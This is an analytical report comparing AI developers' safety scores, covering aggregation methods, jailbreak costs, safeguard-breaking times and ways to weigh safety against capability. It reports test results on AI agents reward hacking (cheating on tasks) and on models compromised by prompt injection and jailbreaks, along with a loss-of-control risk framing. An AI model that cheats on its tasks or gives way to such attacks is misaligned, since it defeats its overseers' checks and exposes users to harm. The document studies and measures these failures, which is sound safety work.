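Of the eight companies also in the Winter 2025 edition, four got lower grades, three kept the same grade and only Meta got a higher one. Mistral is new to this edition.

Some of these changes are tiny. The Institute rounds down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, below the 2.7 needed for a B−, and OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (One passage of the Institute's text still gives OpenAI a C+.) If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one raised OpenAI's grade in it by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 1/(7 × 6), or about 0.024, enough to restore the C+. With fewer reviewers in the domain, each would count for more.

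The Summer edition gives the winter results as letter grades, but these still limit how far the average could have fallen. If the Institute used the same cut-offs in winter, a C+ meant a score of at least 2.3 and below 2.7. Averaging the lowest and highest possible scores for the eight companies puts their winter mean between 1.41 and 1.74. Their summer mean is 1.39, so the mean fell by between 0.02 and 0.35.

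The Institute also added the indicators on incidents and military work, both of which can easily lower a grade, and one reviewer joined the panel. Part of the fall may therefore come from a stricter test.

The domain grades show where companies are weakest.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
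| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Every company's highest grade, sometimes tied with its grade in another domain, is in Information Sharing, Current Harms or Safety Frameworks. No company scores above a D+ on Existential Safety. Reviewers found that even the three highest-scoring companies in that domain had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest because of their research record and their support for outside researchers.

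### Five summaries of the same scores

The nine scores support very different statements about the field.

| Summary | All nine companies | Without Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Mean of the top three | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Mean | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Median | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Worst | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The top three firms average 2.32, about three times the other six firms' average of 0.75. The mean of all nine, 1.27, falls in the gap between Meta and Z.ai and describes neither group well.

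Adding Mistral lowered the mean from 1.39 to 1.27 and the median from 1.10 to 0.88, although no company had changed its behaviour. The Institute chose companies partly by their place on Arena's ranking in April 2026 and partly to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company in the index. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. If the next edition drops DeepSeek and nothing else changes, the mean will rise to 1.38. Comparisons between editions should therefore include only the companies that appear in both, as with the eight above.

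The summaries also respond differently when a company improves. The next table shows how each summary changes if one company gains half a point and the others stay the same.

| Company that gains 0.5 | Change in best | Change in mean | Change in median | Change in worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.50 | +0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | +0.06 | +0.44 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.14 |

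Mistral's half-point gain raises the worst score by only 0.14, because DeepSeek then becomes the worst. Five companies would have to gain a combined 3.4 points to lift the worst score to Meta's 1.32. Those gains would raise the mean by only 0.38.

### Which summary fits which risk

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained when each kind of summary is the right one in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). His subject was public goods, which benefit everyone once they exist. Economists had usually assumed that the total amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer compared that case with two others, where q_i is person i's contribution and Q is the protection everybody gets:

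- summation: Q = Σ q_i
- weakest link: Q = min q_i
- best shot: Q = max q_i

His example of a weakest link is a low, round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the dike along its coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so higher dikes elsewhere don't keep it out. His example of a best shot is a set of batteries that fire at one missile headed for a city. A single hit is enough, so the most accurate battery determines how safe the city is.

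Deliberate misuse of AI is close to the weakest-link case, because an attacker can try one model after another. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but under $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If those four were the only models available, stronger safeguards on Claude would not make the public any safer from this attacker, and fixing Grok alone would only send the attacker to Gemini. FAR.AI similarly concludes that security depends on the weakest group of advanced models an attacker can reach.

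Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. An islander who neglects the dike lowers everyone's protection, including their own, so nobody gains by relying on their neighbours. AI companies do not have the same incentive, because a company whose model helps an attacker bears only a small part of the damage. But his analysis also implies that nobody gains by building much higher than the lowest dike, and AI companies' policies contain something similar. The Institute's reviewers objected that, at every developer with a framework, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

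Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's intentions and they cannot stop it, needs a different summary. The danger is greatest with the most capable systems, so the most important score is that of the company that builds them, which may not be the company with the best safety score. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied on the ECI, and Anthropic's good practices could not prevent an accident at OpenAI. The right summary is therefore the lower of their two scores, OpenAI's 2.28 overall. Even that is too generous, because both companies got a D+ in Existential Safety, the domain closest to the risk. Some reviewers described both as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems.

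This risk can also arise before a model is released. OpenAI was the only company that told the Institute how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of new models, and it said that this testing was finished only after a period of broad internal use. Grades for public products therefore don't cover part of the period when a new frontier model may be most dangerous.

Everyday harm is closest to Hirshleifer's summation case. Bad medical advice and leaks of personal data mostly affect the people who use a particular product, so the total is:

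total harm = Σ u_i × h_i

Here u_i is the amount of use that company i's products get and h_i is the harm per unit of use. Dividing by total use gives a usage-weighted mean, like the one that separates the average request from the typical developer in capability scores. Reliable usage shares do not exist, but weighting by use would clearly raise the score. If the top three companies split 60 per cent of all use evenly and the other six split the rest evenly, the usage-weighted score would be 1.69. If the top three had 90 per cent, it would be 2.16. Both figures are well above the plain mean of 1.27, which counts Mistral as heavily as OpenAI.

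Many people can be harmed despite a high average safety score if the number of users is very large. The Institute's reviewers cited lawsuits that accuse OpenAI and Google of contributing to deaths and self-harm, and both companies rank near the top of the index. Widely used products also attract more lawsuits and press attention, so a record of incidents partly reflects popularity. The reviewers knew only the reported cases, not the harm per user.

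Safety research is the best example of a best shot, because every company can use what one laboratory publishes. FAR.AI reports that known defences already existed for every weakness it found, so the weaker companies' problem was not a lack of better research. A best-shot measure can therefore improve while a weakest-link measure does not.

### Open and closed models on the newest tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Gray Swan writes the test items and keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them.

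*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported the next day that open-weight models fared worst. Gray Swan gives no overall figure for the gap between open-weight and closed models, which varies greatly between tests. The table shows the most and least secure models that Gray Swan or press accounts name. Lower rates are better.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
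|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon, closed) | 94.3% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, open-weight) |
| Reward hacking | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, closed) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash, closed) |
| November attack contest, per attempt | 0.3% (OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, open-weight) |

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones to indirect prompt injection, measured as the probability of compromise across 15 attacks. The gap of 92 percentage points is between the best closed model and the worst open one, so it exaggerates the typical gap. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is far lower than Nvidia's rate but still 28 times Gemini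 4 Argon's.

Reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete its task, shows no such clean division. Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. UA.News reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models did worse, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

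These tests also call for different summaries. Prompt injection exposes people to the weaknesses of the model that they or their employer chose, and attackers cannot switch them to a weaker one. Nemotron's 94.3 per cent therefore matters in proportion to how many people let the model read untrusted material. An attacker seeking help with chemical weapons chooses which model to use, so the worst result matters most.

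A single company can be hard to summarise too, as Google's results show. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, against 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the two best results on prompt injection. Google therefore ranks among the safest or the least safe companies in the field, depending on whether its best or worst model represents it. The Future of Life Institute's Risk Assessment grades cover only flagship models, but attackers can use any product still on the market.

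A low rate can still be a poor defence against a persistent attacker. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds as 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker would then have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and companies can ban accounts. But the calculation shows that the two models differ in how much effort an attacker needs, and that an attacker would eventually succeed against both. Success also depends on skill. In the November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and only 1,179 of those people got past any model's safeguards.

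Gray Swan has a commercial interest in AI security. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's security platform. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Its partnership with Nvidia did not obviously help Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection and in the November contest. Outsiders can examine the results but cannot rerun tests whose items are private. It is therefore reassuring that the British government's testers also found weak refusals in open-weight models.

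Openness may not be the cause of the gap. A closed product includes any filters its developer runs around the model, whereas people who download a model have to add their own. Companies that release open-weight models also tend to spend less on safety, and some closed models did badly. For misuse, though, an open-weight model's test result is an upper limit on its protection, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading it. If one such model were capable enough to be dangerous, the weakest-link score for the field would be close to zero whatever the other companies did.

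### Comparing companies at the same capability

One objection to weakest-link measures is that the companies with the worst safety scores may also have the least capable models. A model that isn't capable enough to help anyone make a weapon needs no safeguard against that use, so including its developer would make the field look more dangerous than it is.

The data support the factual part of this objection. Seven of the Institute's nine companies, all except Z.ai and Mistral, also appear in the earlier comparison of large developers' ECI scores. Their rankings by ECI and by safety score are the same except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places at the top, and DeepSeek and xAI swap places at the bottom. The rank correlation is 0.93, and two random orderings of seven companies would agree this well about once in 300 times. Differences in wealth could explain both rankings.

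One remedy is to leave out companies below a minimum capability, c, and take the lowest safety score among the rest:

W(c) = min { s_i : C_i ≥ c }

Here s_i is company i's score on the index and C_i is the ECI of its best model on 9 June 2026.

| Minimum ECI | Companies left | Lowest safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.47 (DeepSeek) |
| 150 | 5 | 0.87 (Alibaba) |
| 154 | 4 | 1.32 (Meta) |
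| 155 | 3 | 2.01 (Google) |
| 160 | 2 | 2.28 (OpenAI) |

The result depends on the minimum ECI score. Raising the minimum from 154 to 155 excludes Meta and lifts the lowest score from 1.32 to 2.01, although Meta's best model was half a point behind Google's. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either model's ECI score. The minimum should therefore be based on evidence about when a model becomes dangerous, which ECI scores do not provide.

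A case from late 2025 shows both the strength and the limits of the objection. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, found no mention of pre-release safety testing in DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2, an open-weight model. DeepSeek may have run such tests without reporting them. The article accepted that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that DeepSeek should still have tested it, because only testing can show when a model has become dangerous and nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Its example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered after its release that it could produce sexual images of children, and although its distributor eventually withdrew it, copies still circulate.

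A company below the dangerous level this year may be above it next year. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being truly dangerous, above all by helping novices develop biological weapons. The ECI frontier was then 153.4. By June 2026 Alibaba, which had no published safety framework and a safety score of 0.87, had a model at 153.2. DeepSeek described its V4 model of April 2026 as three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and the US government's testers put the lag at eight months. On either estimate, a score that leaves out the followers will be out of date within a year. However, the ECI measures general ability, not knowledge of biology.

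Comparing companies at the dates when their models were about equally capable answers the objection better than excluding the weaker companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's best model scored 150.5 on the ECI, and the Institute gave the company a C+ in its winter edition, or at least 2.3 on the current cut-offs. DeepSeek's best model reached 149.7 in the spring of 2026, and the Institute gave the company 0.47 in its summer edition. DeepSeek thus scored much lower on safety than OpenAI had with a model of about the same ability. The editions differ somewhat, and the overall score includes matters such as whistleblowing that have little to do with misuse, but neither is likely to explain a gap of nearly two points.

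FAR.AI's results also show wide gaps among companies with strong models. Google ranked third among developers on the ECI in June 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost under $300 to break. Some serious abuse does not require a frontier model. The Institute's reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to create sexualised images of others, including minors. The minimum capability for such abuse is so low that every company belongs in the comparison.

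### Counting safety policies

A simpler measure of the field is the number of companies with a published safety framework. The Institute counts five among its nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have none. Worldwide, 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025, a larger number because that count covers more companies.

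A count like this normally only rises. All five companies stayed in the Institute's count even though four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development. The count also gives very different documents equal weight. The Institute's reviewers described Anthropic's document as the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and an officer responsible for it. They considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company names nobody with the authority to act on them. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and Meta's framework gives the board no power over model releases.

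Comparing the five companies that have frameworks with the four that do not is a rough test of whether adopting a framework indicates protection. The domain rows convert each letter grade to the lowest score that earns it.

| Measure | Five companies with a framework | Four without |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.35 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.03 |

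Companies with frameworks do much better overall, but part of that difference is circular, because the Safety Frameworks domain makes up one-sixth of the overall score. The gap shrinks to less than half a point in Current Harms, the domain that comes closest to measuring results. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no frameworks, both got a C− there, while Meta and xAI, which have them, got a D− and an F. This is weak evidence that frameworks fail to protect people, because there are only nine companies and incidents at the larger ones get more publicity. But it does show that having a framework is a poor guide to how a company's products behave.

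Safeguard tests show the same thing more directly. All four models that FAR.AI compared came from companies with published frameworks, yet the cost of breaking their safeguards ranged from under $300 to over $14,000. The two worst results on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test also came from companies with frameworks, xAI and Google.

A framework still tells outsiders what a company has promised and gives regulators something to enforce. A more informative count would include only companies whose final safeguards have held up under independent testing. OpenAI would not have qualified when it released GPT-5.5. Transformer reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the model after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly check the final version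 before its public release.

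## Comparing the pace of safety with the pace of capability

The common claim that AI safety is falling behind AI capability has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each. Suppose that in one year the frontier rises from 150 to 164 on the ECI and a developer's models go from refusing 90 per cent of harmful requests to refusing 95 per cent. Safety looks slower because it gained 5 points while capability gained 14, but the share of harmful requests that the models fail to refuse has halved, which looks fast. Comparing percentage growth does not resolve this, because the ECI has no natural zero. If Epoch AI had set its two anchor models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same 14-point gain would be a rise of 28 per cent instead of 9.

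Published claims about pace often don't state the scale they use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the infrastructure for responsible AI as growing but "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". That infrastructure consists of benchmarks, company policies and government institutes, while deployment is the spread of products. The claim may be sound, but the two have no common unit, so nobody could check it by subtracting one figure from another.

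Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap as a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control for the ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand. They add that a widening gap between the two does not prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may still have room to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

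Evaluators can put capability and protection on a common scale in at least four ways. They can merge the two into one index, convert both into months, check protections at fixed levels of capability, or express both as changes in the chance of a catastrophe.

### Indices that combine ability and protection

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model receives a capability score and a safety score in each area, and a Risk Index combines the two so that greater capability raises a model's measured risk and better protection lowers it.

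Whether safety counts as keeping pace with capability depends on the formula used to combine them in an index. One invented formula multiplies capability by the unsafe share of a model's behaviour, C × (1 − S), where S is safety on a scale from 0 to 1. Another subtracts safety from capability, C − 100 × S. Suppose a developer's old model has a capability of 50 and a safety of 0.6, and its new model has a capability of 75 and a safety of 0.8. Safety has kept pace by the first index, which falls from 20 to 15, but not by the second, which rises from −10 to −5.

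| Formula | Risk of old model | Risk of new model | Safety that would hold risk steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| C × (1 − S) | 20 | 15 | 0.73 |
| C − 100 × S | −10 | −5 | 0.85 |

The same test results make the new model less risky by the first formula and more risky by the second. The designers of a joint index therefore choose the exchange rate between safety and capability, and readers need to know which rate they chose.

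Concordia AI's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found record Risk Indices in all four areas. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model so far rose 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. These figures track running maximums, as the ECI frontier does, so trends by model family are more informative.

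| Model family | Developer | Trend in the Risk Index over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | OpenAI and Anthropic | Low and stable in all four areas |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax | An early spike, then a decline, for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry |
| Grok | xAI | A sharp rise for loss of control |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | A steep rise for biology |

OpenAI and Anthropic gained capability quickly during this period while their Risk Indices stayed low, so by this measure their safety kept pace. The record highs must have come from other developers. Quoting only the 50 per cent rise in loss-of-control risk would wrongly suggest that the companies with the most capable models were becoming more dangerous on the index.

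The platform's other findings are less reassuring. Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. They also made up most of the models for which no other model was both more capable and less safe. On StrongReject, a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only 40 per cent of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. A fixed set of known jailbreaks is easier to resist than a determined expert, so a low index for these two families does not mean that a skilled attacker would fail. The figures are more than a year old, and every developer in the table has since released newer models.

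The Center for AI Safety keeps the two sides apart. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced its AI Dashboard, which ranks models on text ability, vision ability and risk. The ability indices average five benchmarks each. The Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

- refusal to answer virology questions that could help with weapons
- resistance to jailbreaks of AI agents
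- overconfidence on hard academic questions
- willingness to state falsehoods under pressure
- deception in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text adventure games

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best risk score at launch in late 2025, 33.6, and came second on both ability indices. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on both and ninth on risk. It had also just set a new record on the ECI, so in this case several rivals scored better on safety than the model that advanced the frontier.

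The six tests have equal weight, so a 12-point improvement on one moves the Risk Index by two points. Conduct in text games and scenarios makes up a third of the score, as much as virology refusals and jailbreak resistance together. A model could therefore offset weak protection against misuse by behaving well in the games and scenarios. The Center runs every test itself, so the models can be compared on a given day. But a ranking doesn't measure pace, because Google could halve Gemini's risk score and remain ninth if its rivals improved as much. The scores would show the change if the Center kept the same tests from year to year.

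On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis added a safety index to its ability index. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on refusals alone, so the index also counts how often a model answers harmless requests on the same subjects (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score draws on four public evaluations and a fifth, written by Artificial Analysis, that tests whether models still refuse when requests use common tricks to get round refusals. The final score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate and the compliance rate, with more weight on refusals.

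With a hypothetical weight of 0.7 on refusals, a model that refuses everything scores 70 out of 100 on an ordinary weighted average, but zero on a weighted harmonic mean, which is zero whenever the refusal or usefulness score is zero. The weight is again a choice about how much usefulness a given amount of safety is worth.

Artificial Analysis began with harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as offensive cyberattacks, child abuse material and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the correct response depends on judgement or context. This makes the score easier to defend but narrower than its name suggests. The score also doesn't measure what an AI agent does when nobody has asked it for something harmful. If the leading models already refuse nearly all such requests, the index can't show much further progress.

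Artificial Analysis plots the safety index, and separately the refusal rate, against its measure of intelligence. Each point is one model, and the slope shows whether more capable models are safer on that date. The plot shows the capabilities correlation and has the same weakness, since a few developers supply most of the models at the top. It can show pace only if the analyst joins each developer's successive models in order of release. A line that rises to the right then means that safety rose along with capability at that company, and a flat line means that it did not.

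Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with filters in place. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters, as a motivated attacker would. A closed model may therefore appear higher on the plot because of its filters alone.

### What expert hours show about safeguards

Joint indices compare tests that developers can pass in an afternoon. The time a skilled attacker needs to break a model's safeguards is a more demanding measure, and it gives the best public evidence that safeguards have improved. The AI Security Institute's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's attackers tried to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons. They broke the older system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The newer one took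 them more than seven hours and a new method.

The Institute credits the improvement to several companies, which trained models more thoroughly on safety rules, monitored conversations in real time and put more effort into finding and repairing jailbreaks quickly. The improvement was that attackers took longer to find jailbreaks. Once they had them, the jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the answers obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

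Progress was also uneven. Some very recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. Safeguards against biological requests were among the strongest, and the same model could be much easier to break on other subjects. Open-weight models improved least. An analyst could therefore report rapid progress or almost none, depending on which systems and subjects they sampled.

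The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with the average success of attacks from a public contest. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The Institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

The hours needed to break safeguards appear to share a unit with capability, because the Institute also measures cyber ability by how long a task would take a human expert. In its trends report, the Institute estimated that this task length was doubling roughly every eight months. The time needed to break safeguards rose about 40-fold in six months, or one doubling every five weeks. On that arithmetic, safety was growing seven times as fast as capability.

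The conclusion is wrong because, although the units match, one figure measures how much work a model can do and the other measures how much work an attacker must do before the model will help. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break instead of 10 minutes delays an attacker by one working day, once, after which the attacker may have access to a model that can do many days of work. The jailbreak figure also comes from two systems on one heavily defended subject, and it started close to zero, so even a small improvement looks very large in percentage terms.

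### A margin in months

Dates avoid this problem, since both a safeguard and a capability arrive in some month. A developer's margin can be defined as:

margin = t_C − t_S

Here t_S is the month in which the developer first meets a stated safeguard standard, and t_C is the month in which its models first reach the capability that requires it. A positive margin means the safeguard came first. The example below uses invented dates. The standard is that expert attackers need at least 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests, and the capability is guiding a novice through dangerous laboratory work.

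| Developer | Meets the standard | Reaches the capability | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | January 2027 | July 2027 | +6 |
| Second firm | June 2027 | August 2027 | +2 |
| Third firm | January 2028 | October 2027 | −3 |

Although the average margin is nearly +2 months, anyone can get the dangerous help from the third firm's model between October 2027 and January 2028, and the leader's six-month margin does not prevent this. For misuse, the lowest margin is therefore the one to report. If the third firm's model were open-weight, its margin would effectively have no lower limit, because a safeguard added in January would not reach existing copies.

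A margin at one capability level shows whether safety was in time, but an analyst needs margins at successive levels to tell whether it is keeping pace. Suppose the leading firm's margin falls from +6 months to +4 to +2 over three successive levels, while the third firm's rises from −3 to −2 to −1. Safety at the leading firm is ahead but growing more slowly than capability, while safety at the third firm is behind but catching up. Both conclusions are exact, and neither depends on the spacing of the ECI scale.

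Small changes in the pace of capability can turn a positive margin negative. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the Institute estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months in November 2025 and had revised it to 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the Institute could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

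Suppose a company expects to need a safeguard once its models can complete cyber tasks eight times as long as they can today, which takes three doublings. If each doubling takes eight months, the company has 24 months, but if each takes 4.7 months, it has about 14. If the safeguard takes 18 months to build, revising the forecast from the slower pace to the faster one changes the company's expected margin from six months early to four months late, even though the quality and speed of its safety work haven't changed.

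The margin has practical weaknesses. Someone has to choose the standard, and a model that met it in March can fail in May when attackers find a new method, so t_S is not always final. Developers also know before outsiders when an unreleased model has reached a capability, so an outsider who uses the release date will put t_C too late and overestimate the margin.

The Institute uses a related idea for the whole field, the "adaptation buffer", which is the period between when defenders know about or expect a capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. The Institute argues that nobody can keep every model of a given ability well protected forever, because building such a model gets cheaper each year. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay when misuse becomes cheap.

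In the invented example, the buffer lasts three months, from July, when the leader reaches the capability, to October, when the third firm reaches it without protection. If the leader also lacked a safeguard, there would be no buffer. The leader's margin gives the rest of society warning until a follower reaches the capability without protection. If open-weight models remain poorly protected, the lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough guide to how long such a buffer might last.

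### Thresholds as a yardstick

Measuring the margin between safety and capability in months requires an agreed list of capabilities and the protection each one needs. Companies' capability thresholds are meant to be such a list. With them, evaluators can check whether the required protection was in place when a model reached each level, instead of comparing how fast safety and capability advance.

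The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between the capability frontier and the safety range suits this approach. The frontier is the most capable AI anyone has built, and the safety range is the range of capability that people know how to develop and handle safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, by extending the range through safety research or by holding the frontier back. Both can be measured on one capability scale, because a safety technique is rated by the most capable model it still works on.

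Carlsmith's account also allows for a gap between what researchers know and what companies do. A firm with a fairly weak model can be outside the safety range if it has not adopted defences that others have published, while another firm with a more capable model stays inside. The upper limit of the range is the hardest part to locate, and Britain's testers wrote to the prime minister about that uncertainty.

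Companies' published thresholds differ too much to serve as marks on the axis. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks.

| Company and policy date | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None, since this version of the policy dropped the category |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
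| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new attack strategies from a general goal |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depend on what a model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's "Critical" level. Crossing a threshold without safeguards counts as a violation only if the company has set that threshold, so counting violations would favor the company whose policy sets the fewest.

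Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies together with a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still set stricter levels of its own. For misuse they measure expected harm, separately for each way an attack might happen:

expected harm = N × P × h

For each type of attack, the expected harm a year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack. This total is multiplied by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's service and lower if access is restricted. It can be higher than 1 if the weights are open.

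In a hypothetical case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs its victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. With a model's help, they make 1,500 attempts and 3 per cent succeed, so the expected harm rises to $45 million, $25 million more than without the model. The added harm would fall to $5 million if access controls cut the exposure factor to 0.2, and rise to $50 million if open weights raised the factor to 2.

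Safety and capability are now both measured in dollars of expected harm a year. If the company's next model would add $50 million at the same level of access, safeguards must halve the exposure factor to keep pace. The formula also shows why a modest gain in ability can matter a great deal. An attack with five stages, each of which succeeds half the time, works about 3 per cent of the time. Raising each stage's success rate to 60 per cent raises the whole attack's to nearly 8 per cent.

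The numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues say all their cyber values are illustrative, and that better ones would need expert estimates, incident records and audited tests of safeguards. Even the starting point is uncertain. They put the yearly global cost of cybercrime without AI at $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biology, they found too little evidence to set any figure.

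For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal rate and then checking whether a model has broken the trend, without considering harm. They believe that this covers the wording of all three companies' policies. But the ECI frontier rose faster after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, so a new training method can trigger a test based on the rate of progress, just as automated research can. And when one developer sets most of the records, a break in the field's trend may reflect only what happened at that company.

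A threshold is a useful yardstick only if outsiders can tell whether a company has honoured it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 developers' policies and found that in many cases the commitments were too vague to check. The median policy scored about 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, so the median company could triple its score without any new ideas. Companies can also rewrite their thresholds, as the Future of Life Institute found four of them had done with their pledges to pause.

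### Hazard as the common unit

Economists who study catastrophes use the hazard rate, which could serve as a common unit for progress in safety and capability. It is the chance per month that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The chance of a disaster in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent.

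In November 2026 the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University used this unit to study proposals for slowing AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its hazard at time t is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

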